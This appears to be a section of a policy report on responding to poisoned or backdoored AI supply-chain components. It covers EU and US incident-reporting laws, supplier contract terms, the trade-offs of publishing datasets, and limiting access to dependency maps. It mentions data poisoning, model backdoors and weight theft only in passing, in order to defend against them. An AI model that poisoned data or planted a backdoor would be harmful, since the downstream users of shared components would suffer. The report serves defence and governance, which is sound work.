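| Cyber Resilience Act, on digital products | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix for an exploited flaw, or a month after the fuller notice for a severe incident. | Affected users |
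| AI Act, on the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay. A voluntary code allows up to five days for a serious security breach, such as theft of the weights. | No specific duty to warn users |
| AI Act, on high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Usually within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, 10 for a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Organisations using a system must immediately tell its provider |

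NIS2 works through national laws, so details differ between countries. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements start in December 2027. The duty in the last row doesn't apply yet because it depends on the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July amendment postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The General Data Protection Regulation separately sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting most breaches of personal data, which could apply if someone stole the insurer's claims archive.

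These laws still leave gaps for shared components. Most of the duties depend on how serious the disruption or harm is, so a company that finds a backdoor nobody has used may not have to report it. If unpaid volunteers maintain service-chats, none of the laws in the table would require them to warn its users. It isn't settled whether a file of weights without a program counts as software under the Cyber Resilience Act.

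### Legal duties in the United States

The United States has no single law on reporting attacks on AI. A company's reporting duties depend on its industry, its size and sometimes the state where it operates.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Companies with publicly traded shares | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material to investors |
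| Federal banking regulators | Banks | 36 hours. Their service providers must warn affected banks as soon as possible about serious disruption. |
| New York's financial regulator | Banks, insurers and others it licenses | 72 hours, including for some incidents at suppliers |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding ones | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
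| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| Federal critical infrastructure law of 2022 | Organisations named in CISA's final rule, once it takes effect | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |

The AI laws are narrow. SB 53, for example, counts theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The 2022 federal law might cover more users of AI, but companies were still waiting for CISA's rule in February 2026.

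Another federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, makes voluntary warnings less risky by protecting companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats or defences in the ways it allows. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the law will lapse on 11 December 2026. Congress had already moved the date from 30 September. The White House task force has discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fearing legal consequences, but the discussions have created no new protection.

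If the law lapses, companies can still share information, but their lawyers may take longer to approve sharing it. An organisation can reduce the delay by pre-approving a template that covers versions, hashes and dates and leaves out customers' data.

### What to put in supplier contracts

A contract can require warnings that the law does not. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, advice to manufacturers from the US law firm Foley, gives the example of an inspection tool that starts missing defects after a supplier updates its model. Without a record of what changed, the manufacturer can't tell whether the model has been poisoned or just works worse on new products.

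Foley recommends that suppliers agree to:

- List the product's models, datasets or types of dataset, software packages and outside services, and update the list after retraining or changing a component.
- Give notice of important changes before they affect production.
- Warn the customer about compromised components and problems with the integrity of data.
- Require the same information from their own suppliers.
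- Cooperate with an investigation and allow an audit if inaccurate records contributed to a failure.

The advice doesn't include a deadline for warnings. A contract needs one, and should specify when it starts to run. Confirming a backdoor may take weeks, so the insurer could require the supplier to send a warning within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect that someone has altered or stolen a component. The supplier would then send the versions, hashes and dates as it learned them. A shorter limit might help, but only if the supplier has staff on call.

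For suppliers that keep their components secret, Foley suggests an outside security review, fuller disclosure under stricter confidentiality, or escrow, in which an independent party holds the details and releases them under agreed conditions. Escrow helps in an emergency only if that party answers at night and the supplier keeps the records current. Foley also warns that a supplier's own statement may not be strong enough evidence for a court or a forensic investigation.

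Small customers may be unable to change a large provider's standard terms, and people who download a free model usually have no support contract. Regulation can improve a customer's position. DORA, for example, requires financial companies' technology contracts to include help during incidents. For important functions, suppliers must also report developments that could seriously affect their service. An EU insurer can therefore present some of these terms as a legal requirement. For free components, it has to follow the maker's notices itself or pay another company to do so.

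### Whether to publish datasets and models

The case for openness conflicts with part of Comiter's 2019 Belfer Center paper. Comiter proposed that organisations keep the data behind critical AI systems private by default, because attackers could use it, and justify any exceptions in writing. He recognised that open sharing has legitimate benefits but thought it the wrong default where security matters most.

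Comiter also acknowledged that outsiders often need published data, models and methods to check whether an AI system treats people fairly, even though publishing them makes attacks easier. He gave the example of software that helps courts set bail, which has to be both fair and secure. As a compromise, he suggested letting a trusted third party audit the system while its components stay unpublished. The auditor could also look for poisoned data, but it would hold many organisations' secrets, which would make it an attractive target.

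Secrecy doesn't always keep useful data from an attacker. Comiter described a military system that identifies enemy aircraft by their radar signatures. Even if the military protected its dataset perfectly, the enemy could build a similar one using its own aircraft.

Supporters of openness argue that more people can check a published component, and several discoveries support this argument. Düzgün could scan every public repository on Hugging Face for malicious files, and Thiel could investigate LAION-5B because its links were public. Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its weights or training data in the same way.

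But publishing something doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. LAION-5B had been public for about 21 months before Thiel reported the abusive material. In the case of the xz backdoor, openness helped both the attacker and the developer who caught it. The attacker spent years gaining the trust of an open project and became one of its maintainers. The developer then noticed that logins were slow, examined the software to find out why, and discovered the backdoor. If the software had been closed, he might have noticed the delay but been unable to find the cause.

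Much of the disagreement comes from confusing permission to read a component with permission to change it. A project can let everyone inspect a dataset while allowing only a few people to alter it, with a second person approving each change. Outsiders can then look for poison without being able to add any. Comiter's concern about attackers who only need to read the data still applies. Publication is therefore more useful where poisoning is the main danger and outsiders will check the data, while secrecy is more useful where attackers would benefit from a substitute model and can't easily collect similar data.

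An organisation that keeps its data private can still publish the dataset's name, version, history and hash. Others can then recognise a compromised copy without seeing its contents. The organisation should hash whole files rather than short personal records, because an outsider could guess a customer's details, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

### Keeping the dependency map out of attackers' hands

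A dependency map could help an attacker choose a target. It shows which components are most widely shared and which links staff consider uncertain, and an attack on those links might go unnoticed.

Hiding information about public models offers less protection, because attackers can collect it themselves. Anyone could use public pages to repeat much of Ma and colleagues' work and find the most widely used base models. An organisation's list of its private systems, suppliers and replacements is more sensitive and harder to reconstruct.

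The organisation can let responders search the full map while other staff see only their own systems. It should log searches and require a second person's approval to export the full map. These limits have to allow for emergencies, when the on-call responder may need the full map at 3 a.m.

Suppliers can answer customers' questions without sharing their maps. A customer sends the hash of a compromised file, and the supplier says which versions of its product, if any, used that file. An attacker posing as a customer could reconstruct the map by submitting the hashes of popular components one at a time, so the supplier should verify who is asking and limit the number of questions.

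Organisations can also limit what attackers learn by disclosing a problem in stages. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a fix is ready, which gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw they might not have known about. But when someone has poisoned a dataset, at least one attacker already knows, and a long delay mainly leaves other users uninformed.

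The maintainers of service-chats should publish the altered versions and hashes as soon as they have checked them. They don't need to publish a list of exposed organisations, since users can search for the hashes themselves.
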